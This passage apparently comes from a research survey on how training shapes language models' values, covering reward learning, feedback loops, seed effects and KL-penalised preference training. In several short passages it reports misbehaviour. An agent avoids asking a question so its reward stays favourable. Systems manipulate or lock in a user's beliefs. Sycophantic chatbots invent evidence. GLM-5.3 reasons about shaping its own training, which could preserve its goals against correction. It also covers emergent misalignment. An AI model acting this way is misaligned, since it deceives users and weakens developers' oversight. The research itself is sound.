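| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
| Same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

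The standard agent does worst when both parents would say "doctor". Asking would give it the doctor's reward function, so it avoids asking, stays half committed to banking, and scores 4.9 by its own accounting.

These scores partly reflect the decision to treat the mother as right. An agent that asked the father by default would be just as uninfluenceable, and the two agents would choose different careers whenever the parents disagreed. So protecting the learning process from manipulation doesn't make learners converge unless their designers also choose the same default. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers would have to decide a great deal in advance.

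### When people change in response

The child's parents have fixed answers, but a system's actions can change real people's minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function depend on their current state of mind, which the system can alter.

In one of their examples, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them breaks even after two rounds, so over any longer period its best policy is to convert him.

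If the system judges everything by Bob's initial values, which seems safer, the outcome depends on when it meets him. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he loses interest. Two identical systems would therefore aim to keep him in opposite states if one met him before his conversion and the other after. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on Bob's newer views may not help, because by then he may endorse the state he is in. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises the same concern about whole societies, where widely used assistants that match people's past preferences could slow changes in values.

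Making the system short-sighted would stop it from converting Bob, because it benefits from that only after three rounds. But clickbait gets a good response now and loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans far enough ahead will avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person thinks it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing. They also argue that the usual way of training language models on human comparisons resembles judging by a person's final values. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so training may reward answers for persuading them. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

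People's values seem to shift over time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on individual participants' moral choices and tested them on later sessions. For participants with unstable preferences, the models became less accurate over time in three of four settings.

Conversations with a language model can also shift how people weigh personal goals against social ones. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Before writing one piece of advice, some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-generated text. The researchers had instructed the models not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. Even so, participants who had a conversation then gave personal goals, such as their own success, more weight relative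 to social ones than the reading group did. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations.

By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. A value learner that surveyed these people straight after a conversation would learn slightly different values from one that surveyed them a task later. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot tried to change people's moral judgements in five-minute chats. The effects lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

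### Feedback loops between models and users

Even a small shift could grow if developers train the next model on it and that model passes it on to more people. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models such a loop mathematically. In each round, users pick their favourite from several of a model's outputs, the next version learns from their picks, and their tastes drift towards what the new version produces.

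Suppose 55% of a model's answers are short, and users who see one short and one long answer pick the short one 55% of the time. Each round, users choose between two randomly drawn answers, the model learns to match their choices, and the rate at which users pick short over long moves halfway towards the model's new share of short answers. After ten rounds, more than 99% of the answers are short. If both figures start at 45% instead, fewer than 1% are short. Wei and colleagues prove that any output with distinct features can take over in this way if it starts with a large enough advantage.

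Data from outside the loop can prevent this. If half of each round's training data is a fixed, even mix of short and long answers, both starting points end up within one percentage point of 50% after ten rounds. Wei and colleagues prove that with a large enough share of fixed data, the model and its users approach the same equilibrium from any starting point. They confirmed the results in experiments with image generators and GPT-2, a small language model. But the equilibrium depends partly on the fixed data, so two developers who use different fixed data may still reach different equilibria.

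*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which people count the same evidence twice. Many users estimate a quantity, each from their own imperfect measurements. A language model combines their opinions and reports the result. Users treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier opinions. The model then learns from their updated views.

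If the model gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, each user gives the model's a weight of λ₂, and there are N − 1 users, then everyone converges on the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is less than 1. When it is greater than 1, they all become confident of the same false value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. The false value depends on chance errors in the early measurements, so two separate groups would generally settle on different values.

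Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four contested topics. In each round, these simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On every topic, the group's opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The simulated people never received new evidence, so they had nothing to correct their opinions.

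Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users is more mixed. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious ideas in a year of messages that people sent to ChatGPT models through another website. Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. At all three dates when a new version replaced an old one, the trend turned downwards. When they followed the most active users and controlled for other factors, all six measures suggested that updates reduced diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence and say that other changes over time may have affected it.

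A loop can also form within a single conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user who is undecided about a claim. In each round, the user states an opinion, and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. Honest evidence supports the truth 60% of the time. A sycophantic reply selects or invents evidence for whatever the user just said. The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5. After twelve more replies for one side than for the other, the user is 99% sure of that side.

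Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer, and which answer users came to believe depended on the opinions they happened to express early on. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, users became this sure of the false answer significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. Restricting the chatbot to true statements and telling users that it might be sycophantic each made this outcome less common, but even together they didn't eliminate it. The simulations concerned a factual question. Someone who uses a flattering chatbot to work out what they value might be at similar risk, and would have no outside fact to check the answer against.

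The model's stated views can also change during a conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions.

Models may also begin to consider how their actions affect their own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts they reviewed at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, where the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future models. A model that reasons this way could behave well during training to keep its goals from changing, much as the child in the grid world avoids asking a question whose answer would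 make it a doctor. In these transcripts, GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals.

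## How much do random seeds change what a trained model does?

Feedback loops can magnify small differences between learners, and some of these differences arise by chance in every training run. The random seed sets the starting values of any new weights and the order of the data. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, it also affects which answers the model produces and is scored on. Two runs with the same seed can still differ slightly, because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

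Both runs get the same evidence about what people want, so any lasting difference between the resulting models comes from chance.

### How equally good models can differ

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the training data. Many settings of the weights can give the same low loss.

Suppose a reward model has only two weights, one for each extra hundred words and one for each extra correct fact. As before, one answer in every training pair is a hundred words longer and has one more correct fact, and people pick it 73% of the time. The loss is lowest when the two weights add up to 1. One run starts with weights of 0.6 for length and 0 for facts, and another starts with 0 and 0.6. The longer answer always has the extra fact, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount. The first run ends with weights of 0.8 and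 0.2, and the second with 0.2 and 0.8.

Both runs reach the same loss, and more data of the same kind won't change either of them. But when a padded answer is two hundred words longer than the alternative and has two fewer correct facts, the first run gives it a 77% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 23%.

In this example, the weights could change gradually from one solution to the other without raising the loss. In a large network, a region of higher loss, called a barrier, may separate two solutions. Researchers picture the loss as the height of a landscape over all possible weights, and call a low region a basin. To test whether two trained models share a basin, they blend the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each blend. If the loss stays low for every blend, the models are linearly connected.

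Models in separate basins can still behave identically. For example, one network might use its first unit to detect length and its second to detect facts, while another does the reverse. Averaging their weights would mix the two functions in each unit, so researchers sometimes match up the units first.

Researchers first studied these differences in smaller language models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) credits McCoy and colleagues with showing in 2020 that models trained with different seeds can generalise differently to unfamiliar data. In 2022, D'Amour and colleagues reported that runs with nearly equal accuracy can differ in their individual predictions and on measures of bias. They called this problem underspecification, because the data and the accuracy target don't specify which of many models training will produce.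 Later work linked these differences to basins. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* describes experiments in which fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early Google language model, were often not linearly connected, while those that were connected generalised similarly. Copies of RoBERTa, a similar model with much longer pretraining, tended to be connected.

### High and low path dependence

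AI alignment researchers describe two extremes. Under high path dependence, small details of training cause large differences in how the final model handles new cases. This could happen because features that a model learns early keep it from learning others. For example, a reward model that already predicts ratings well from response length has little error left to train it to track factual accuracy. Under low path dependence, most training runs produce much the same model, either because one solution is clearly best or because later training erases what the model learned earlier.

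| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Behave differently on new cases | Behave much alike |
| Tests halfway through training | Reveal a lot about the final model | May reveal little, because later training can replace what they found |
| Early changes to the training | Have lasting effects | Mostly fade |
| Two developers using one recipe | Must match its small details | Can differ in small details |

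High path dependence would make it easier for a developer to shape a model's values early and check that they had taken hold, but the result of each new run would be hard to predict. Low path dependence would make results repeatable, including any bad ones.

The degree of path dependence probably varies between training methods, and perhaps between behaviours of the same model. Low path dependence is harder to establish than high path dependence, because a few inputs are enough to show that two models differ, but showing that they are equivalent would require comparing them on nearly all inputs.

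### How training runs separate and come back together

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* compares runs throughout pretraining. It covers five sizes of small language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds each. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two runs' predictions for the next piece of text, and it went through four phases:

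- Until about step 16, every run gives nearly equal probability to every piece of text, and the distance between runs hardly changes.
- From step 16 to step 256, the runs learn how common each word is and quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start to use context, each in its own way, and move sharply apart.
- After that, they slowly come back together. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest finish about as far apart as they started.

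The loss fell throughout, so in the third phase the runs' predictions were getting closer to real text even as they moved further from each other. This can happen when models learn different things first. Suppose people prefer the first answer 90% of the time on each of two questions, and two models both start by predicting 50%. If one model learns people's preference on the first question and the other learns it on the second, both improve, but they now disagree on both questions.

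The runs converged well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than they began. Nouns, verbs and adjectives, which a model's advice mostly depends on, varied more than grammatical words.

Chance seems to matter most at the beginning of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) made small changes to otherwise identical runs. Early in training, even extremely small changes reliably sent the runs towards different low points of the loss, but this sensitivity faded quickly. They measured the distance between the networks' weights, the loss barriers before and after matching up the units, and the similarity of the networks' internal activity. These measures show that the networks differ internally, but such networks can still behave alike.

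The training method also affects how long a network keeps traces of its starting point. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of different sizes. With a basic training method and a low learning rate (small steps), all of them got at least 99.5% of the training images right, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 85% down to 59%, depending on the size of the starting weights. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap almost unchanged.

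Other training methods removed most of the gap. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, cut it from 26.5 points to 4.3. The basic method, with larger steps and a penalty on large weights, cut it to 0.3 points, and a well-tuned standard recipe eliminated it.

Suppose we add such a penalty to the tiny reward model, so that each step also shrinks both weights by 0.1%. The difference between the weights then shrinks by 0.1% per step too, because the data change both weights by the same amount. It starts at 0.6 and falls to 0.22 after 1,000 steps and 0.004 after 5,000. Both runs therefore end up with weights close to 0.5 and 0.5, and both give the padded answer a 50% chance. They agree only because the penalty favours equal weights.

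Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights and averaged over ten seeds, so their experiment doesn't measure differences between seeds. It does show that a gap can persist through more training of the same kind and disappear under a different method.

### Separating differences in training from noise in the test

Two fine-tuned models can get different scores on a safety test even if training had the same effect on both, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest next word. If researchers test each trained model k times and average the results, then

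variance between scores = variance from training + (variance from sampling) / k

so a single test of each model mixes the two sources together.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much sampling alone changes a model's answers by testing four fixed models on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, and an AI judge classified each answer as refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same verdict on 18% to 28% of the requests. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% of the verdicts changed, partly because of rounding and partly because the judge was inconsistent.

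Verdicts varied mostly in unclear cases. In one model, Larsen found that verdicts were unstable for 89% of requests about copyrighted text and for none of the requests about self-harm. Differences between training runs might also appear mostly in unclear cases, since a small shift in a model can change its answer only when the decision was already close.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instructions and answers, repeating each run with five seeds, and measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. The results varied most across seeds for a Llama model with about one billion weights, whose copies fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests after four passes through the data.

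That 9-point gap includes sampling noise, because the test ran at a temperature of 0.7. If a model fulfils about 78% of 440 requests, sampling gives its score a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five tests of the same model would typically span 5 points or less. Sampling alone would rarely produce a gap this large, although the widest of many gaps is bound to be partly due to chance. Fine-tuning left the models fulfilling substantially more unsafe requests than before with every seed, so the direction of the change was much more stable than its size.

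In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a much larger model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. They gave each copy the same 1,000 questions and had it always choose the most likely next word, to remove randomness from the answers.

| Run | Average score | Answers without the requested final line | Median share of Greek in the reasoning |
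|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 3 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

The usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test, about 3.4 points, accounts only for chance in which questions are included. The standard deviation across three runs was 4.4 points, but with so few runs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had drawn conclusions from smaller differences between single runs, and had to withdraw five of those conclusions.

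The model learned to reason in Greek with every seed, as the training examples repeatedly demonstrated, but its habit of ending with the requested line varied widely. Values that the training data demonstrate consistently might likewise vary less between seeds than values the data rarely demonstrate, but this experiment didn't test values.

### Opinions and the questionnaires that measure them

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on values in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three language models on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers in the training data from 0% to 100%. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 by the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority.

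The experiment used three seeds for each model and each of five training methods. The typical standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. Changing the data from all Republican answers to all Democratic ones moved one model's score from 0.00 to 0.99, so data that clearly favoured one side mattered far more than the seed.

Chance could determine which side a model leans towards when the mix is nearly even. If the average score is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.076, about four in ten runs will score below 0.5, which means they lean Republican.

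The training method affected the size of this variation. Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimisation on fixed pairs of answers gave standard deviations of 0.012 to 0.023. For two of the three models, the standard deviation rose to 0.064 when the second stage was a form of reinforcement learning that scores the model's own answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that different seeds lead the model to produce different answers during training, which receive different rewards. This is a small version of the bandit problem, where early luck affects what a system learns from.

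These scores are fairly stable across seeds, but they may not measure opinions. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so models trained on more Democratic answers looked more Republican. The models seem to have learned partly to choose certain option numbers. Three ready-made chat models without this training were also sensitive to order. About half the time, they chose a different answer when the options were reversed than they did under other versions of the questionnaire. Two runs can therefore agree on a questionnaire because both tend to choose option 1.

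### Reward models from different seeds

A reward model's scores are its learned values, so if the scores differ between seeds, the learned values differ too. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) reports on ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions and scored answers from 1 to 20. For a typical answer, the ten scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points.

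Only differences between scores matter, so the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores is a better measure. The variance of this gap averaged 2.37 for ordinary chat but only 0.09 for reasoning problems, giving standard deviations of about 1.5 and 0.3 points. If the preferred answer scored 1 point higher on average across many such reward models, about a quarter of the models would rank the two answers the wrong way round with the chat variance, but almost none would with the reasoning variance.

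This is probably because reasoning problems have right answers that the models can learn to recognise, while the quality of a chat reply is more a matter of taste. If so, chance most affects the kind of judgement that value learning is supposed to capture.

Developers sometimes train several reward models and keep the best. *Speculative inferences* mentions a text summarisation project that chose among three to ten seeds this way. But accuracy on familiar comparisons is a weak guide to which reward model has the right values. Eisenstein and colleagues found that almost equally accurate reward models often chose different answers, and that a language model trained against one of them became closely fitted to that reward model's preferences.

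### Is emergent misalignment a matter of luck?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it broadly harmful, which is called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it also gave dangerous advice on subjects unrelated to programming. If emergent misalignment appeared in only some runs with the same data, it would be a striking case of path dependence in values.

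There is little direct evidence on this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on thirteen datasets, but used only one seed for each combination. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misaligned answers could differ greatly across eight types of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Two seeds could likewise produce equal rates of different kinds of harm, so a seed study would need to measure each type separately.

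Indirect evidence suggests that chance plays a limited part. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the base model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Harmfulness would not be this predictable before fine-tuning if chance during training largely decided which questions got harmful answers.

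Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with several learning rate schedules, hoping that one would produce a model that fit the advice equally well without becoming broadly harmful. None did so to any meaningful extent. Some runs looked better at first, but the differences shrank as the researchers tested more answers, so they were probably mostly sampling noise. This is some evidence for low path dependence, although changing the schedule is not the same as changing the seed, and another method might still find such a model.

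Surface features of the data make a clear difference. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training examples but changed their format, for example by turning medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo misalignment almost immediately, but once the researchers had adjusted for a seemingly minor property of the training data, while keeping its meaning, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Two developers' models may therefore differ because of details in their data that neither thought important.

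### Which behaviours are stable across seeds

The effect of a random seed appears to depend heavily on the stage of training at which it is varied. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. They fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds for each combination. Changing the fine-tuning seed altered the biases slightly, though a little more than it altered factual knowledge. The overall pattern of biases depended mainly on the base model.

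Chang and colleagues separated the effect of the pretraining run from that of its data. They pretrained models on 25 datasets with three seeds each, gave each base model the same safety training twice with different seeds, and recorded how often each of the 150 resulting models refused each of about 3,200 harmful requests. The correlation between two models' refusal patterns was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they shared data but had different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 when both the data and the pretraining seeds differed. A new pretraining seed therefore changed the pattern of refusals much more than new data did.

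The seed number itself had little to do with the differences between models. When one pretraining run was repeated with its original seed, models from the two runs had an average correlation of only 0.844. This fits the finding that tiny differences early in training can grow.

For the overall refusal rate, however, the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation between models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%.

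These studies suggest that a new seed in later training usually preserves broad tendencies, especially ones the training data demonstrate clearly. Models fine-tuned with different seeds reason in the same language, lean the same way after training on one-sided data, and show similar patterns of bias and refusal. Exact rates of harmful behaviour, close decisions and judgements of taste are less stable, and a new pretraining run can considerably change how a model responds to particular requests. *Speculative inferences* guessed that fine-tuning large language models would be highly path dependent because developers stop pretraining them long before they have finished learning. The 0.984 correlation is evidence against this, at least for refusals in small models.

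It is hard to check whether the same holds for the largest models. Chang and colleagues' models had at most one billion weights, and they note that pretraining even a seven-billion-weight model once took another team about 15,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Most developers can't afford to repeat such a run to see what changes. But when Chang and colleagues compared two sets of pretraining data using one model from each, 23% of the comparisons gave the wrong answer about which set led to more refusals.

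## Does later training erase the values a model starts with?

Models built on different companies' base models start much further apart than two runs that differ only in their random seed, which share a design and training text. Developers may then train these models on the same human feedback, which could either make them more alike or preserve the differences between their base models.

Suppose two base models, asked to name the greatest thing ever, answer either "love" or "freedom". The first answers "love" four times as often as "freedom", and the second does the reverse. Their developers train both against the same reward model, which scores "freedom" 1 point higher than "love", and penalise each trained model for moving away from its base model.

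### What the penalty preserves

The ideal result of this training depends on the base model. Christian and colleagues write it as

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and exp(x) means eˣ. Lambert's version of the formula divides the reward by β. Here β multiplies the reward, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

| β | First model | Second model | Gap in the probability of "freedom" |
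|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 4 to 1 for "love" | 4 to 1 for "freedom" | 60 points |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 for "love" | 10.9 to 1 for "freedom" | 51 points |
| 2 | 1.8 to 1 for "freedom" | 30 to 1 for "freedom" | 32 points |
| 5 | 37 to 1 for "freedom" | 594 to 1 for "freedom" | 2 points |

At β = 1 the two models still usually give different answers, but at β = 5 both nearly always choose "freedom". The first model starts to favor "freedom" when β passes 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4. The models' odds of choosing "freedom" always differ by a factor of 16, because training multiplies both by the same amount. As both odds grow, that factor makes less difference to how often each model chooses "freedom".

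The first model stops partway at β = 1 because moving further would add more to the penalty than to the reward. Suppose "freedom" scores 1 point and "love" scores 0, and the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base model, divided by β. An unchanged model scores 0.20 on average with no penalty. A model that always answers "freedom" scores 1, but its penalty is 1.61. The best total, 0.30, comes from answering "freedom" 40% of the time. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short general proof that the total equals a constant minus a multiple of the divergence from the formula's answer, so the total is highest when the model matches that answer.

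Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(β × reward) as the evidence. For learners whose priors wash out, the evidence gets stronger as data accumulate. But in reward training, developers set β, and more comparisons only make the reward model more accurate. Even if a million extra comparisons established that people prefer "freedom" by exactly 1 point, the first model would still usually answer "love" at β = 1.

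When the rewards are tied, the difference between the models remains at every value of β, however weak the penalty. If "love" and "freedom" get the same score, one model keeps its base odds of 4 to 1 and the other keeps its base odds of 1 to 4.

Korbak and colleagues explain why developers usually keep the penalty. Without it, the ideal model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. This would be a problem even with a perfect reward function, because a language model should be able to produce more than one text. In practice, training for reward alone has made models less fluent and more repetitive. The penalty preserves the base model's variety, but it also preserves the base model's leanings.

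Real training may also stop well short of the ideal. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The length of training and the size of its steps can therefore matter as much as β.

### Reward models have starting points too

In the example, both developers used the same reward model. But developers usually build a reward model from a language model, and it may keep some of that model's leanings. Suppose the first developer's reward model scores "love" 1 point higher, while the second developer's scores "freedom" 1 point higher. Raising β then makes the two language models differ more. At β = 5, the first favors "love" by 594 to 1, and the second favors "freedom" by the same odds.

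Christian and colleagues looked for such leanings in ten leading public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. They had each model score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing ever. They then compared two groups of words from a list psychologists compiled. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends", concern relationships.

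When asked about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the models were asked about the worst thing, so the models weren't simply giving high scores to familiar words. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

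A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. For the worst thing, only the difference in care words clearly reversed.

These ten models also differ in their training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't prove that the base models caused the differences. Christian and colleagues therefore checked the language models themselves. A small Llama model ranked agency words relatively higher both before and after instruction training, and a small Gemma model did the same with communion words.

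Christian and colleagues also used the penalty formula in reverse, to find a reward function that would turn one model into another. Such a function exists for any two models. Apart from scale and a constant, each answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give it. They calculated these rewards for 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models, giving more weight to answers that at least one of the models was likely to produce. In all 21, turning Gemma into Llama would require a higher reward for "Freedom" than for "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion weights, so larger models may not be closer to agreement.

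### Does more preference data close the gap?

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama model with about three billion weights and a Gemma model with about two billion. They used the same set of about 77,000 comparisons and identical settings for both. The gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, before either model had been trained on every comparison once, and a gap remained.

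A gap that levels off suggests path dependence, but when Christian and colleagues trained the models on larger datasets, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the gap shrank as the data grew. Largely closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

That figure doesn't hold for other base models. In another experiment, reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. After about 100,000 comparisons, the gap between them and the others hadn't narrowed and may have widened. A public pair of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also still differed clearly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their developer had used a technique meant to preserve the base model's language ability, which may have preserved its leanings too.

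The training runs used small models, fixed seeds and a method that adjusts relatively few weights. The measurements during training relied on one-word answers to a single question. The runs show that models trained on identical data can end up with different values, but they don't establish how many comparisons a large commercial model would need. Most preference data probably contain little information about whether love is better than freedom, so this case is close to that of tied rewards.

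In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models after preference training. They studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, an expert privately gives it one star, and the model chooses what the expert would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind often choose an indirect phrase like "not amazing".

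Murthy and colleagues interpreted the choices with a model from psychology in which each phrase has a total value:

total value = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × appearance

Information is how well the listener can work out the true rating, kindness is how good the listener will think the rating is, and appearance is how well the phrase conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The speaker chooses better phrases more often. One can use a language model's choices to estimate the three weights and the projected balance, which ranges from 0 (fully kind) to 1 (fully honest).

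The experiment combined two starting models (Llama and Qwen, each with seven or eight billion weights), two sets of preference data and two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses fixed pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes its own answers and a reward model scores them.

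The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. Both Qwen and Llama put more weight on information after training on data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions than after training on data that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama with every dataset and method used, and the two models' overall profiles didn't converge.

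The exception was PPO, under which the projected balance ended near 0.7 in all four combinations of model and data. Under DPO, Qwen's went almost to 1, while Llama's stayed lower. The PPO runs may have ended up close together because they all used the same reward model, which is what the penalty formula implies when β is large. Their shared value was still higher than the averages for human speakers in an earlier study, which ranged from 0.36 to 0.49 depending on the speaker's goal, though that study used a slightly different rating scale.

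### When preference training changes a model's stance

Supervised fine-tuning may shape a model's values more than preference training, which usually comes after it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen base models through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing.

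Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained instead on the other dataset, a synthetic set of instructions and answers called Alpaca, its neutral answers barely increased, but its supportive ones rose by 15 points.

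These shifts matched the training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a side, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could set a model's stance on immigration without meaning to. A Qwen model moved in the same direction as the Llama model on each dataset, which suggests that enough clear examples can bring the stances of different base models closer together.

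Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, though a few were large, such as a 27-point rise in support for climate action under one method. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar values and differ mainly in style, such as tone or length. Under the penalty formula, two stances with equal rewards keep their starting odds, so data like these should leave a model's stance roughly unchanged.

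To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They trained models to prefer the supportive answers in one condition and the opposing answers in the other. Besides PPO and DPO, they used SimPO, which works like DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point. The table shows changes in percentage points for the Llama model that had been trained on WildChat.

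| Method | Immigration: support after training for support | Immigration: opposition after training for opposition | Abortion: support after training for support | Abortion: opposition after training for opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |
| DPO | +53 | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |

DPO could move two copies of the same model to nearly opposite positions on abortion. Preference training can change values when preferred answers consistently express different values from rejected ones, but the same pairs of answers had very different effects depending on the training method.

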